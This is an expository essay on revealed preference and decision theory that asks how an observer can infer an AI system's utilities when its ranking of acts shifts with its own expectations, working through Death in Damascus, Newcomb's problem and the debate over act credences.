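# Inferring an AI's utility function from its choices when its preferences depend on what it expects to choose

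## What does it take to read a utility function off choices?

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that infers what an agent wants from what it chooses. It usually produces a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the agent prefers. An observer can then describe the agent as choosing the option with the highest number. Economists developed the theory to study shoppers, but it needs only a record of choices, so it also applies to committees, firms and AI systems. Researchers have already fitted utilities to the answers of language models. The inference is simplest when all the choices follow one fixed ranking. Some agents have no such ranking of their acts, because how good an act looks to them depends on how likely they think they are to do it. What an observer can still learn about these agents depends on which parts of the standard theory still apply to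 them.

The economist Paul Samuelson started the theory of inferring preferences from choices in 1938. *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) recounts that he hoped to explain what consumers buy without mentioning utility. But in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a strengthened form of Samuelson's axiom implies that a utility function exists. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) states the underlying principle roughly as follows: if an agent chooses x when it could have chosen y, we can infer that it prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

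### Choices that fit a ranking

A *menu* is the set of options available in one choice. A *choice function* records what the agent chooses, or may choose, from each menu. For a menu of tea and coffee, it might return only tea, or both drinks if the agent would take either.

Ties are hard to observe. Border suggests asking the agent to strike out the options it rejects and counting the rest as chosen, which works in a laboratory but not in a shop. Even then, a tie could mean that the agent is indifferent or that it can't compare the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* describes a test in which one option gets a small bonus and the agent chooses again. An indifferent agent will now take the option with the bonus, while an agent that can't compare the options may still take either.

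Three conditions on choice functions matter most for what follows.

*Sen's alpha*, named after the economist Amartya Sen, is the condition that an agent who chooses x from a menu still chooses x when other options are removed. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) retells a version of an example by the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which a diner violates this condition. The diner picks steak tartare from a menu of chicken, steak tartare and frog legs, but picks chicken when the frog legs are removed. These choices are reasonable because frog legs on the menu are a sign of a good restaurant, where the diner is willing to risk the tartare.

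*Expansion* says that if an agent chooses x from each of two menus, it also chooses x from their union. *Notes to Preferences* (Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff 2022) gives the example of a teacher who is among a university's best in classical logic and among its best in non-classical logic, and who must therefore be among its best logic teachers. Expansion fails in an example of Border's, where the agent treats every pair from x, y and z as a tie but will choose only x or y when all three are available. Option z is chosen from {x, z} and from {y, z}, but not from their union. Alpha still holds, because x and y are also chosen from every pair that contains them.

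*WARP*, the weak axiom of revealed preference, demands more than alpha and Expansion together. If the agent chooses x when y is available, it never chooses y from a menu containing x unless it may choose x too. Schenone's example is a traveller with three possible holidays:

| Menu | What the traveller may choose |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Brussels | Amsterdam |
| Brussels, Korea | either |
| Amsterdam, Korea | either |
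| Amsterdam, Brussels, Korea | Amsterdam or Korea |

The traveller's choices satisfy Alpha and Expansion but violate WARP. Brussels is a permissible choice from a smaller menu that includes Korea, but from the full menu Korea is permissible and Brussels is not.

From every menu, the traveller chooses whatever no other available option beats in a pairwise comparison. Schenone proves that choices always have this form under an axiom that combines a case of alpha with a case of Expansion. But the traveller has no *ranking*, meaning a comparison that is complete (of any two options, one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). Brussels is as good as Korea and Korea is as good as Amsterdam, but Brussels is not as good as Amsterdam, so no assignment of numbers can reproduce the pattern exactly.

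Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that WARP closes the gap. Suppose an agent chooses something from every finite menu. Then its choices satisfy WARP exactly when one complete and transitive ranking explains them all, in the sense that from each menu the agent chooses the options that rank highest. The proof is short. Say that x ranks at least as high as y when the agent may choose x from the pair. This comparison is complete, because the agent always chooses something. For transitivity, suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, and offer all three:

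- If the agent may choose z from the three, then by WARP it may also choose y, since it was willing to choose y with z available.
- If it may choose y, then by the same reasoning it may choose x.
- So x is among its choices from the three in every case. Having chosen x with z available, it cannot reject x in favour of z when only those two remain, and x ranks at least as high as z.

The argument uses only menus of two and three options, which reduces the data an observer needs. Ten options form 1,023 menus, but only 165 of them are pairs or triples. If some of these are missing, WARP may not be enough. Border describes an agent observed on only three pairs, who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. These choices satisfy WARP because no two options appear together more than once, yet no ranking fits them. For incomplete records like this, an observer needs Houthakker's stronger axiom,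 which rules out contradictions along whole chains of choices.

### From an order to a scale

Arrow's result yields an *ordinal* utility function, in which only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so their averages can't be used to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example. An even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even gamble between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the gambles even though nothing about the agent has changed.

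John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this in 1944 by using choices among lotteries with known probabilities. They assumed that the agent's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, and added two axioms. *Continuity* requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. *Independence* requires that if B is at least as good as A, mixing each with the same third prize, at the same probability, leaves their order unchanged. An agent meets all four conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by expected utility for some utility function on the prizes. Expected utility is the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

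The measurement itself is simple. Take someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Now offer Bangkok for certain against a lottery over the other two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, then

u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Had Amsterdam been 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4, with the new scale given by u′ = 4u + 1. In general, any two utility functions that fit the same preferences over lotteries differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, so utility is unique up to scale and zero point. Ratios of differences stay the same. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But choices don't determine absolute levels of utility or how one agent's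 utility compares with another's. Two people could make identical choices even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. In the paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, one of a hundred tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400 when every other ticket pays nothing. If we compare expected utilities and cancel the terms the options share, the first preference requires 0.34 u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires the reverse. No utility function for money can satisfy both, though an ordinary ranking of the four lotteries can include both preferences. So a chooser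 can pass Arrow's test and still have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

### When the agent supplies the probabilities

Outside casinos, nobody hands the agent its probabilities. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) dealt with this by splitting the agent's situation into three parts. *Outcomes* are the final results it cares about. *States* are features of the world that it is uncertain about and cannot control. An *act* is a rule assigning an outcome to each state. Savage then placed six axioms on the ranking of acts. In outline:

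1. The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which act is better (the sure-thing principle, a relative of Independence).
3. The order of the outcomes is the same whichever state obtains.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
5. The agent is not indifferent among all acts.
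6. The states divide finely enough that altering an act's outcome on any one small piece, however drastically, never overturns a strict preference.

From a ranking that meets these conditions Savage derived both a unique probability P for the states and a utility u for the outcomes, the latter unique up to scale and zero point. The agent ranks each act A by

U(A) = sum over states s of P(s) × u(outcome of A in s).

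Here u is *outcome utility*, the value the agent puts on a final result, and U ranks acts. Because the acts don't influence the states, U(A) is also the *causal expected utility* of A.

Choices between bets routinely reveal an agent's beliefs. For example, an agent might choose between winning a prize if a coin lands heads and winning the same prize if it lands tails. If the agent strictly prefers the bet on heads, and values the prize equally either way, it thinks heads is more likely.

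The same fact makes single choices hard to interpret. The *Decision Theory* entry describes someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The utilities in this table are only for illustration.

| Act | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable: 1 | miserable and wet: 0 |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable: 0.8 | comfortable: 0.8 |

Walking without the umbrella has an expected utility equal to the probability of no rain. A walker who puts the chance of rain at 10 per cent leaves the umbrella at home, because 0.9 is more than the 0.8 for taking it. At 30 per cent the same walker takes it, because 0.7 is less than 0.8. The ranking of acts has reversed, though the utilities of the outcomes are the same. Another walker, who puts the chance of rain at only 10 per cent but hardly minds carrying an umbrella and so assigns 0.95 to walking with one, also takes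 it. An observer who sees someone set out with an umbrella cannot tell whether that person thinks rain is more likely or minds the umbrella less. To get from a ranking of acts to a utility function for outcomes, the observer has to separate the beliefs from the values.

Savage's theorem does separate probabilities from utilities, but it requires a ranking of every possible assignment of outcomes to states. That includes acts nobody could perform, such as one that results in a miserable wet walk even in sunshine. The theorem also assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose one agent thinks rain and no rain equally likely, while another gives rain a probability of one third but cares twice as much as the first about everything that happens in the rain. The two agents rank acts identically, because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility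 in each state. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent an agent whose utilities vary with the state in this way.

A further objection uses a story about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences among acts stay the same. Savage's construction still returns the old Holmes's probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe his mind. The theorem establishes only that some possible expected-utility maximiser would have these preferences. We need other grounds for believing that the agent in question is one. This gap may matter less for machines, depending on the observer's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists machines, along with plants and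 institutions, among agents whose preferences an observer can reconstruct from behaviour without claiming to describe any mental state. That reconstruction may be enough for an observer who wants to predict choices. But an observer who wants to know what a system would do if its beliefs changed must separate its beliefs from its utilities correctly.

A utility function is *identified* when the data, together with stated assumptions, are compatible with only that function, up to harmless rescaling. Identification is not enough in practice, because real records are finite. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility* that utilities fitted to larger and larger sets of choices can converge to the wrong function, even though the complete set of choices would allow only one. They also give a remedy for acts that pay money. If the agent always prefers an act that pays more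 in every state, then in a broad class of models any experiment that recovers the preferences also recovers the utility function.

### The assumption of a fixed ranking

Arrow, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage all took for granted that the agent's ranking holds still while the agent makes up its mind. For a shopper choosing fruit that is hardly an assumption at all, since the apples look no better or worse as she begins to expect that she will buy them. In Savage's formula it takes the form of a single P, which serves for every act on the menu and does not move during deliberation. But an agent's leaning towards an act can be evidence about the states, for instance when someone else has tried to predict the choice. Then P shifts as the agent comes to expect one act or another, U shifts with it, and the order of the acts may change before the agent has done anything. (Whether an agent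 can have probabilities for its own acts is itself in dispute, although some theorems supply them.)

The assumption to be tested is that an agent's ranking of its options stays the same while it considers what it will choose. Dropping this assumption altogether would leave nothing to infer. Bossert and Suzumura note that if preferences may vary in any way with the context of choice, the hypothesis that an agent picks what it most prefers has no behavioural implications, because some set of preferences would fit any record of choices. An observer of a self-predicting agent therefore needs a definite account of how the agent's ranking changes with its expectations, and of which choices those changes permit.

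## How can predicting one's own choice change what one prefers?

An agent's expectation about what it will do can change how it ranks its acts in two ways. In the *belief route*, the expectation is evidence about the world, such as what a rival has predicted, so it changes the probabilities of the states but not the utilities of the outcomes. In the *taste route*, the expectation changes the utilities themselves. For example, someone who has counted on a promotion minds missing it more than a colleague who never expected one, although both end up in the same job.

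Both routes begin with an *act credence*, the probability an agent assigns to performing an act. In the belief route, an observer has to infer a single utility function for outcomes, which is obscured by probabilities that change as the agent deliberates. In the taste route, the observer has to infer how the agent's utilities for outcomes vary with what it expects to choose.

### How a leaning becomes evidence

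Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, keeps Savage's formula for U but lets the agent assign probabilities to its acts as well as to the states. The agent can then ask how likely a state is, given that it does a particular act. With two acts, A and B, the probability of a state K is

P(K) = P(A) × P(K given A) + P(B) × P(K given B).

P(A) and P(B) are the act credences. If the two conditional probabilities stay fixed, moving credence from B to A moves P(K) towards P(K given A). This changes U for every act whose payoff depends on K, including B. The act need not cause the state K. For example, the agent can't change a prediction made last week, but it can still change its opinion about what the prediction was.

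### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), which adapts a tale at least a thousand years old. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because the appointment was always in Aleppo. In the paper's version, the man knows how Death works. Death follows an appointment book, compiled weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions, which lists a city for the next day. The man dies if and only if he is in that city.

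Suppose that survival is worth 2 in Aleppo and 1 in Damascus, that death is worth 0 in either, and that the book is right with probability 0.9 whichever city he goes to. Let p be his act credence in going to Aleppo. The probability that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p, and the probability that it names Damascus is 0.9 − 0.8p. He survives in Aleppo only if the book names Damascus, and in Damascus only if it names Aleppo, so

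U(Aleppo) = 2(0.9 − 0.8p)

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Act credence in Aleppo (p) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.10 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Aleppo |
| about 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.82 | Damascus |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Damascus |

The ranking reverses at p = 17/24, or about 0.71. A man who is sure he will stay in Damascus thinks Aleppo far better. As he becomes more confident that he will go, Aleppo looks worse to him and Damascus looks better, and by the time he is 90 per cent sure of going he would rather stay. The walker with the umbrella also reversed a ranking without any change in outcome utilities, but only because the chance of rain was different. The man in Damascus reverses his because his expectation about his own choice has changed, with no new information from outside.

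The reversal requires a fairly accurate predictor. With these payoffs, Damascus is the better act only if the man thinks the book names Aleppo with probability above 2/3. That probability cannot exceed the book's accuracy, however sure he is of going to Aleppo. If the book were right only 60 per cent of the time, a man certain of going to Aleppo would still value Aleppo at 0.8 and Damascus at 0.6. His beliefs would shift as he deliberated, but he would prefer Aleppo throughout.

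With a better predictor, shifts in the agent's beliefs can hide small differences in outcome utility. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a version in which Death predicts perfectly, the agent values its life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. When the agent's credence in staying is 0.9, staying is worth $100 to it and fleeing $899. When its credence in fleeing is 0.9, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99. The $1 cost is the only asymmetry in the agent's tastes, and an observer who saw either ranking would learn almost nothing about it.

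Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use the name Decision Dependence for the claim that what a person ought to do, given their beliefs, sometimes depends on what they believe they will do. Going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus are both *self-frustrating*: being confident that one will choose either option makes the other look better.

### Instability without a predictor

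A choice can be self-frustrating without any predictor if the agent's act and the state share a cause. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, discusses an example by the philosopher Andy Egan in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but a certain brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it.

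To see the effect in numbers, suppose that Mary has the lesion with probability 0.8 if she shoots and 0.2 if she doesn't, and that she misses exactly when she has it. If s is her act credence in shooting, the probability of the lesion is 0.2 + 0.6s, and

U(shoot) = 10 × (0.8 − 0.6s) − 10 × (0.2 + 0.6s) = 6 − 12s.

Mary prefers shooting to not shooting as long as s is below one half. While she thinks she probably won't shoot, she has reason to believe that she has no lesion and would hit. Once she thinks she probably will shoot, she has reason to believe she would miss.

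Egan offered the case as a counterexample to *causal decision theory*, the view that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest U. He thinks it is plainly irrational for Mary to shoot, yet shooting has the higher U when she starts out confident that she won't. Armendt replies that the calculation holds only for the beliefs she has when she makes it. Coming to prefer shooting gives Mary evidence that she has the lesion, and when she recalculates with that evidence, holding back has the higher U. Whether or not this reply rescues causal decision theory, an observer's report that Mary prefers shooting is incomplete unless it includes how likely she thought she was to shoot.

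### Confidence that feeds itself

A predictor can also make an agent's leaning grow. In Skyrms's "Nice Demon", a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will do and arranges a reward for that act. If the prediction is right, Act 1 pays 1 and Act 2 pays 2. If it is wrong, the agent gets nothing. The agent is sure that the demon predicts perfectly, so its credence that the demon predicted Act 1 equals its credence p that it will do Act 1:

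U(Act 1) = p

U(Act 2) = 2(1 − p).

Act 1 is better whenever p exceeds 2/3. Skyrms starts the agent at p = 0.9, where Act 1 is worth 0.9 and Act 2 only 0.2. If the agent responds by becoming more confident that it will do Act 1, the gap widens, until at p = 1 the acts are worth 1 and 0. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 values Act 1 at 0.5 and Act 2 at 1, so the same process makes it more confident that it will do Act 2. Both acts are therefore *self-reinforcing*, meaning that high enough confidence in either act favours that act.

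The two agents have the same outcome utilities, the same opinion of the demon, and the same menu, but they choose differently. An observer who applied ordinary revealed preference to the agent that started at 0.9 would conclude that it valued the prize for Act 1 more than the prize for Act 2, when it actually valued the Act 1 prize half as much. The agent prefers Act 1 only because it expects the demon to have put nothing behind Act 2.

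Skyrms also describes a "Mean Demon", which penalises the act it predicts, by 50 for Act 1 and by 100 for Act 2. Now U(Act 1) = −50p and U(Act 2) = −100(1 − p). The acts again tie at p = 2/3, but Act 1 is now better below that point and worse above it. In game theory terms, the agent plays a pure coordination game with the Nice Demon and a zero-sum game with the Mean Demon.

### Newcomb's problem

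Newcomb's problem, the most famous problem about a predictor, lacks this kind of reversal. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

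Treat dollars as utilities, and suppose that the predictor is right with probability 0.99 whichever choice the agent makes. If p is the agent's act credence in taking only the opaque box, the probability that the million is there is 0.01 + 0.98p. So

U(one box) = 10,000 + 980,000p

U(both boxes) = 11,000 + 980,000p.

The agent's prediction of its own choice greatly affects how much money it expects to get. As p goes from 0 to 1, the value of taking one box rises from 10,000 to 990,000. But the value of taking both rises by the same amount and is always 1,000 higher. The million is equally likely whichever act the agent chooses, so changing its probability doesn't affect the comparison. As Armendt notes, an agent that grows more confident of taking both boxes never gets a reason to think it would do better by taking only one.

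This is a case of *dominance*, where one act has a better outcome than another in every state. Changing the probabilities of the states can't reverse a ranking based on dominance. Neither act dominates the other in Death in Damascus or the Nice Demon, so beliefs can change the ranking.

| Problem | p is the act credence in | Difference in causal expected utility | Effect of raising p |
|---|---|---|---|
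| Death in Damascus | Aleppo | U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus) = 1.7 − 2.4p | turns against Aleppo above about 0.71 |
| Nice Demon | Act 1 | U(Act 1) − U(Act 2) = 3p − 2 | turns in favour of Act 1 above 2/3 |
| Newcomb's problem | one box | U(one box) − U(both boxes) = −1,000 | none |

Newcomb's problem is famous because people disagree about whether U is the right thing to maximise. *Evidential decision theorists* instead maximise the evidential value V(A), the expected utility given that the agent does A. V is 990,000 for taking only the opaque box and 11,000 for taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal theorists' reply that a good decision aims at good results, not merely at signs of them. An observer who sees an agent take only the opaque box therefore can't be sure which decision rule it uses, since it may want money as much as anyone and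 still not rank acts by U.

### Expectations that change what outcomes are worth

The taste route does not require a hidden state. The value of y to an agent that expected x is v(y|x). Sarver (2024), in *Expectations-Based Reference Points*, expresses the same idea as u(c|r), the utility of consuming c when the reference level is r. A reference level is the standard against which a person experiences a result as a gain or a loss.

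Lecture slides from Columbia University explain why expectations might set that standard. Suppose someone is offered a job that will pay either $50,000 or $100,000. If they take it, the lower salary could well feel like a loss because they had hoped for the higher one, even though they have never earned $100,000 and would not earn it by declining. But they have that hope only if they take the job, and whether they take it depends on how the possible salaries would feel, so their expectation and their choice depend on each other.

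Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, resolve this circularity by requiring that the person's expectations be rational, meaning that the behaviour she expects is optimal for her given that she expects it. More than one expectation can meet this requirement, as the example of a shopper deciding whether to buy a coat shows. The values are only for illustration.

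| | She expected to buy | She expected not to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying | 5 | 2 |
| Value of not buying | 3 | 4 |

If she expected to buy, going home without the coat feels like a loss, and she prefers buying by 5 to 3. If she expected to keep her money, parting with it feels like a loss, and she prefers not buying by 4 to 2. Her preferences are self-reinforcing, like those of the agent facing the Nice Demon, but she has learned nothing about the coat, its price or anyone's predictions. One result in *A model of reference-dependent preferences* is that people will pay more for a good the more likely they thought they were to buy it.

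These effects may not always show in behaviour. The shopper does better if she expects to buy the coat and buys it (5) than if she expects not to and doesn't (4). Sarver distinguishes the plans a person will actually follow from the best of those plans, and a shopper who forms the best one buys the coat. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, choices without uncertainty maximise "consumption utility", the value of what a person consumes apart from any sense of gain or loss, so that sense affects behaviour only when there is uncertainty. To detect it, an observer therefore has to look at risky choices or allow for people who are stuck with an inferior plan.

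A record of preferences under different expectations would not by itself separate taste from belief. The man in Damascus can fill in the shopper's kind of table too:

| | He is sure he will go to Aleppo | He is sure he will stay in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Aleppo | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Value of Damascus | 0.9 | 0.1 |

These four numbers alone are also consistent with the man enjoying surprising himself and disliking each city because he expected to be there. We could test this by having a coin toss decide what the appointment book says and telling the man so. Aleppo would then be worth 1 to him and Damascus 0.5 at every value of p, and he would no longer appear to enjoy surprise. No similar change would affect the shopper, because her preferences never depended on a prediction.

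### Why AI systems may face predictors

Few people ever meet an exact copy of themselves or anyone who can predict their decisions nearly perfectly. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) expect AI systems to face the situations in these thought experiments frequently, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's source code or model weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. They base this expectation on what copying and inspection make possible, not on observed cases.

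The simplest cases arise when an agent faces a copy of itself. MacDermott and colleagues describe a *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent must cooperate or defect against an opponent running identical source code, and can find out what the code does only by deciding. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors get $1,000 each. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. If the agent leans towards cooperating, that is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, but defecting still earns the agent $1,000 more whatever the copy does.

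In other games between copies, a copy's expectation about its own choice would change how it ranks the options. Suppose two copies of a system must each pick one of two servers without communicating, and each works faster alone. A copy that leans towards the first server has evidence that its twin does too, so it has reason to prefer the second, as in Death in Damascus. If the copies instead had to meet on the same server to share their work, each would have reason to follow its own leaning, as with the Nice Demon.

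Prediction doesn't require a second agent with interests of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, a set of notes or a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the simulation is perfect, they always choose the same act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. A less accurate model, or some randomness in the agent, weakens the connection without removing it.

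The source of randomness in an AI system's choices can affect whether predicting its own choice changes its preferences. Suppose a system draws its choices at random and knows that it picks Aleppo with probability exactly 0.7, while a developer has predicted its choice by running a copy that makes its own independent draw. The copy had a 0.7 probability of picking Aleppo whatever the system now does, so the system's choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction and cannot change its preferences by changing that belief. If the system is unsure of its own tendencies, however, any sign that it leans toward one city is evidence about what the copy probably picked, which can in turn change its preferences.

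The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general form of this point. When a choice and a prediction have a common cause, an agent that already knows about the cause learns nothing further about the prediction from its choice. Ellery Eells used this to argue that evidential decision theorists should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since a rational agent knows the beliefs and desires that produce its choice. Critics answer that some agents don't know their beliefs and desires, or don't know how these lead them to act. Simon Huttegger, who developed Eells's approach further, accepts that it can fail when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. An AI system could easily be in that position, because a developer who holds the weights can put a question to a thousand copies of the system before the system itself sees it, and the system need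 not know how they answered.

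## Can an agent have probabilities for its own acts?

The man in Damascus changes his ranking of the two cities only because he has an act credence, an opinion about which city he will go to. Some philosophers deny that anyone can hold such an opinion about an act while still deciding whether to do it. If they are right, an agent that is still deciding has no act credences for its ranking to depend on. The dispute also affects how much we can learn about an agent's mind from representation theorems, such as Savage's, which derive probabilities and utilities from a ranking.

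### The case against act credences

The classic denial comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who argues in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) that an adequate decision model must not contain probabilities for acts, even implicitly. By an act he means something the model treats as fully under the agent's control.

One of Spohn's reasons is that an agent doesn't use the probabilities of its own acts when choosing. It chooses the act it likes most, and how much it likes an act depends on what it expects to result and how much it likes those results. He concludes that neither choices nor preferences could reveal these probabilities, and that a model of the beliefs behind choices should leave them out.

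He also argues that bets cannot measure an agent's credence in its own acts. A common measure of someone's credence in an event is their *betting rate*, which is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on the event, divided by the prize. If that price is 90 for a prize of 200, their credence is 0.45. But suppose the bet is on the agent's own act A, and the agent values B above A by 4, so that it will do A only for a gain of more than 4. If offered a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, it buys the bet, does A and comes out ahead. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, it declines. The price is two thirds of the prize both times, so the agent is responding to the size of the gain, and the bets measure its willingness to do A rather than its belief that it will.

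Spohn's principle affects more than acts. If an event E is more or less likely depending on whether the agent does A, the laws of probability require that

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not A)].

An agent with a probability for E therefore has one for A as well. If the man in Damascus thought it 50 per cent likely that the book names Aleppo, his act credence in Aleppo would have to be (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. Spohn accepts the consequence that a deliberating agent has no unconditional probability for any event that depends on its acts in this way. The man then has no unconditional probability for where Death will be, and U is undefined for both cities.

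Isaac Levi, who coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction, has a different argument. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, restates it. With numbers added, for an agent that values A at 5 and B at 3, it goes like this:

1. An agent choosing between A and B must regard each as a serious possibility. If it is certain that it won't do B, then B is not one of its options.
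2. Suppose the agent has act credences and that they equal its betting rates.
3. Offer it a bet that pays 10 if it does A. It can now combine either act with taking or refusing the bet. Even if the bet costs 10, doing A and taking the bet is worth 5, while the best it can get by doing B is 3. So it should be willing to pay the whole prize.
4. Its betting rate for A is therefore 1, and it is certain that it will do A.
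5. But then B was never an option.

The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only acts available to a rational agent would be the ones it ought to choose. Principles of rational choice could then never rule out an available act. Levi thinks they must sometimes do so, and he therefore rejects the assumption that the agent has act credences of this kind.

### Replies to the sceptics

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects to Levi's use of the bet. The agent's confidence that it will do A should determine whether it is willing to take the bet considered alone, and it may be unwilling to do that even though it is willing to take the bet together with doing A. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, yet unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt that they will change lanes. An agent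 that slightly doubts it will do A shouldn't pay 10 for a chance of winning 10. Levi answers that the agent in his example can't have this doubt, because doing A with the bet is one of its options, and it is therefore certain that it will carry out that combination if it chooses it.

But Levi says that his conclusion depends on equating credences with betting rates. He allows that an agent may have credences about its options if it doesn't use them to calculate expected values, though he thinks they would then be useless. Rabinowicz agrees that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, because offering the bet changes how likely the act is, but he blames this on the method of measurement. An offer of a bet on an ordinary event can also lower our confidence in it, since we may suspect that the person offering knows something, but we don't conclude from this that we had no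 credence beforehand.

The argument from bets is also too broad. A large enough bet on what someone will do next year gives them a reason to do it, so the argument would imply that nobody can predict their own future choices. Yet Levi accepts such predictions, and Spohn came to accept them in later work.

Rabinowicz describes a bet that avoids the problem. The agent agrees to trade a bet on A at a stated price without any idea whether it will buy or sell. Suppose its credence in A is 0.6 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 6, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At a price of 5, buying has an expected value of 1 and selling has −1. An agent that judges each option by its worst expected value will therefore trade only at 6, and the price reveals its credence. The agreement gives the agent no new motive to do A, because it doesn't know which side of the bet it will be on. Rabinowicz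 concedes that such complete uncertainty is rare, and that the agent would refuse under Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty. The example is a reason to think act credences have some link to betting, but it is hardly a practical way to measure them.

James Joyce disputes the claim that act credences do no work. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses a version of Mary's shooting problem in which 30 per cent of people have the lesion. Of these, 70 per cent shoot, and they miss. Of the people without it, 10 per cent shoot, and they hit. With the payoffs as before, shooting initially has a causal expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, against 0 for holding back. But the shooter's act credence in shooting is only

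0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28.

The shooter prefers an act she thinks she probably won't do. As in Armendt's account of Mary, that preference is evidence that she has the lesion. Joyce holds that she should not act on her evaluation until she has taken all such evidence into account. Her credence about whether she will shoot matters because it affects her beliefs about what shooting would cause, although U contains no separate term for it.

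Rabinowicz makes a similar point about Death in Damascus, and adds that act credences can save effort, since an agent has little reason to think hard about an unattractive act it is unlikely to choose. Spohn replied that this treats decision theory as a theory of how deliberation proceeds, and he considers it entirely inadequate for that purpose. His reply defends a narrow version of his principle, but it doesn't help an observer whose agent revises its beliefs as it deliberates.

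These arguments rest on Spohn's sense that it is absurd to attach a probability to something we can do at will. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives a case in which prediction and decision clearly differ. A volunteer has a chip in her brain through which neuroscientists can control her thoughts, and they tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She predicts that she will walk, but she hasn't decided to. The case shows that we can predict an act without deciding on it, but leaves open whether we can do both at once.

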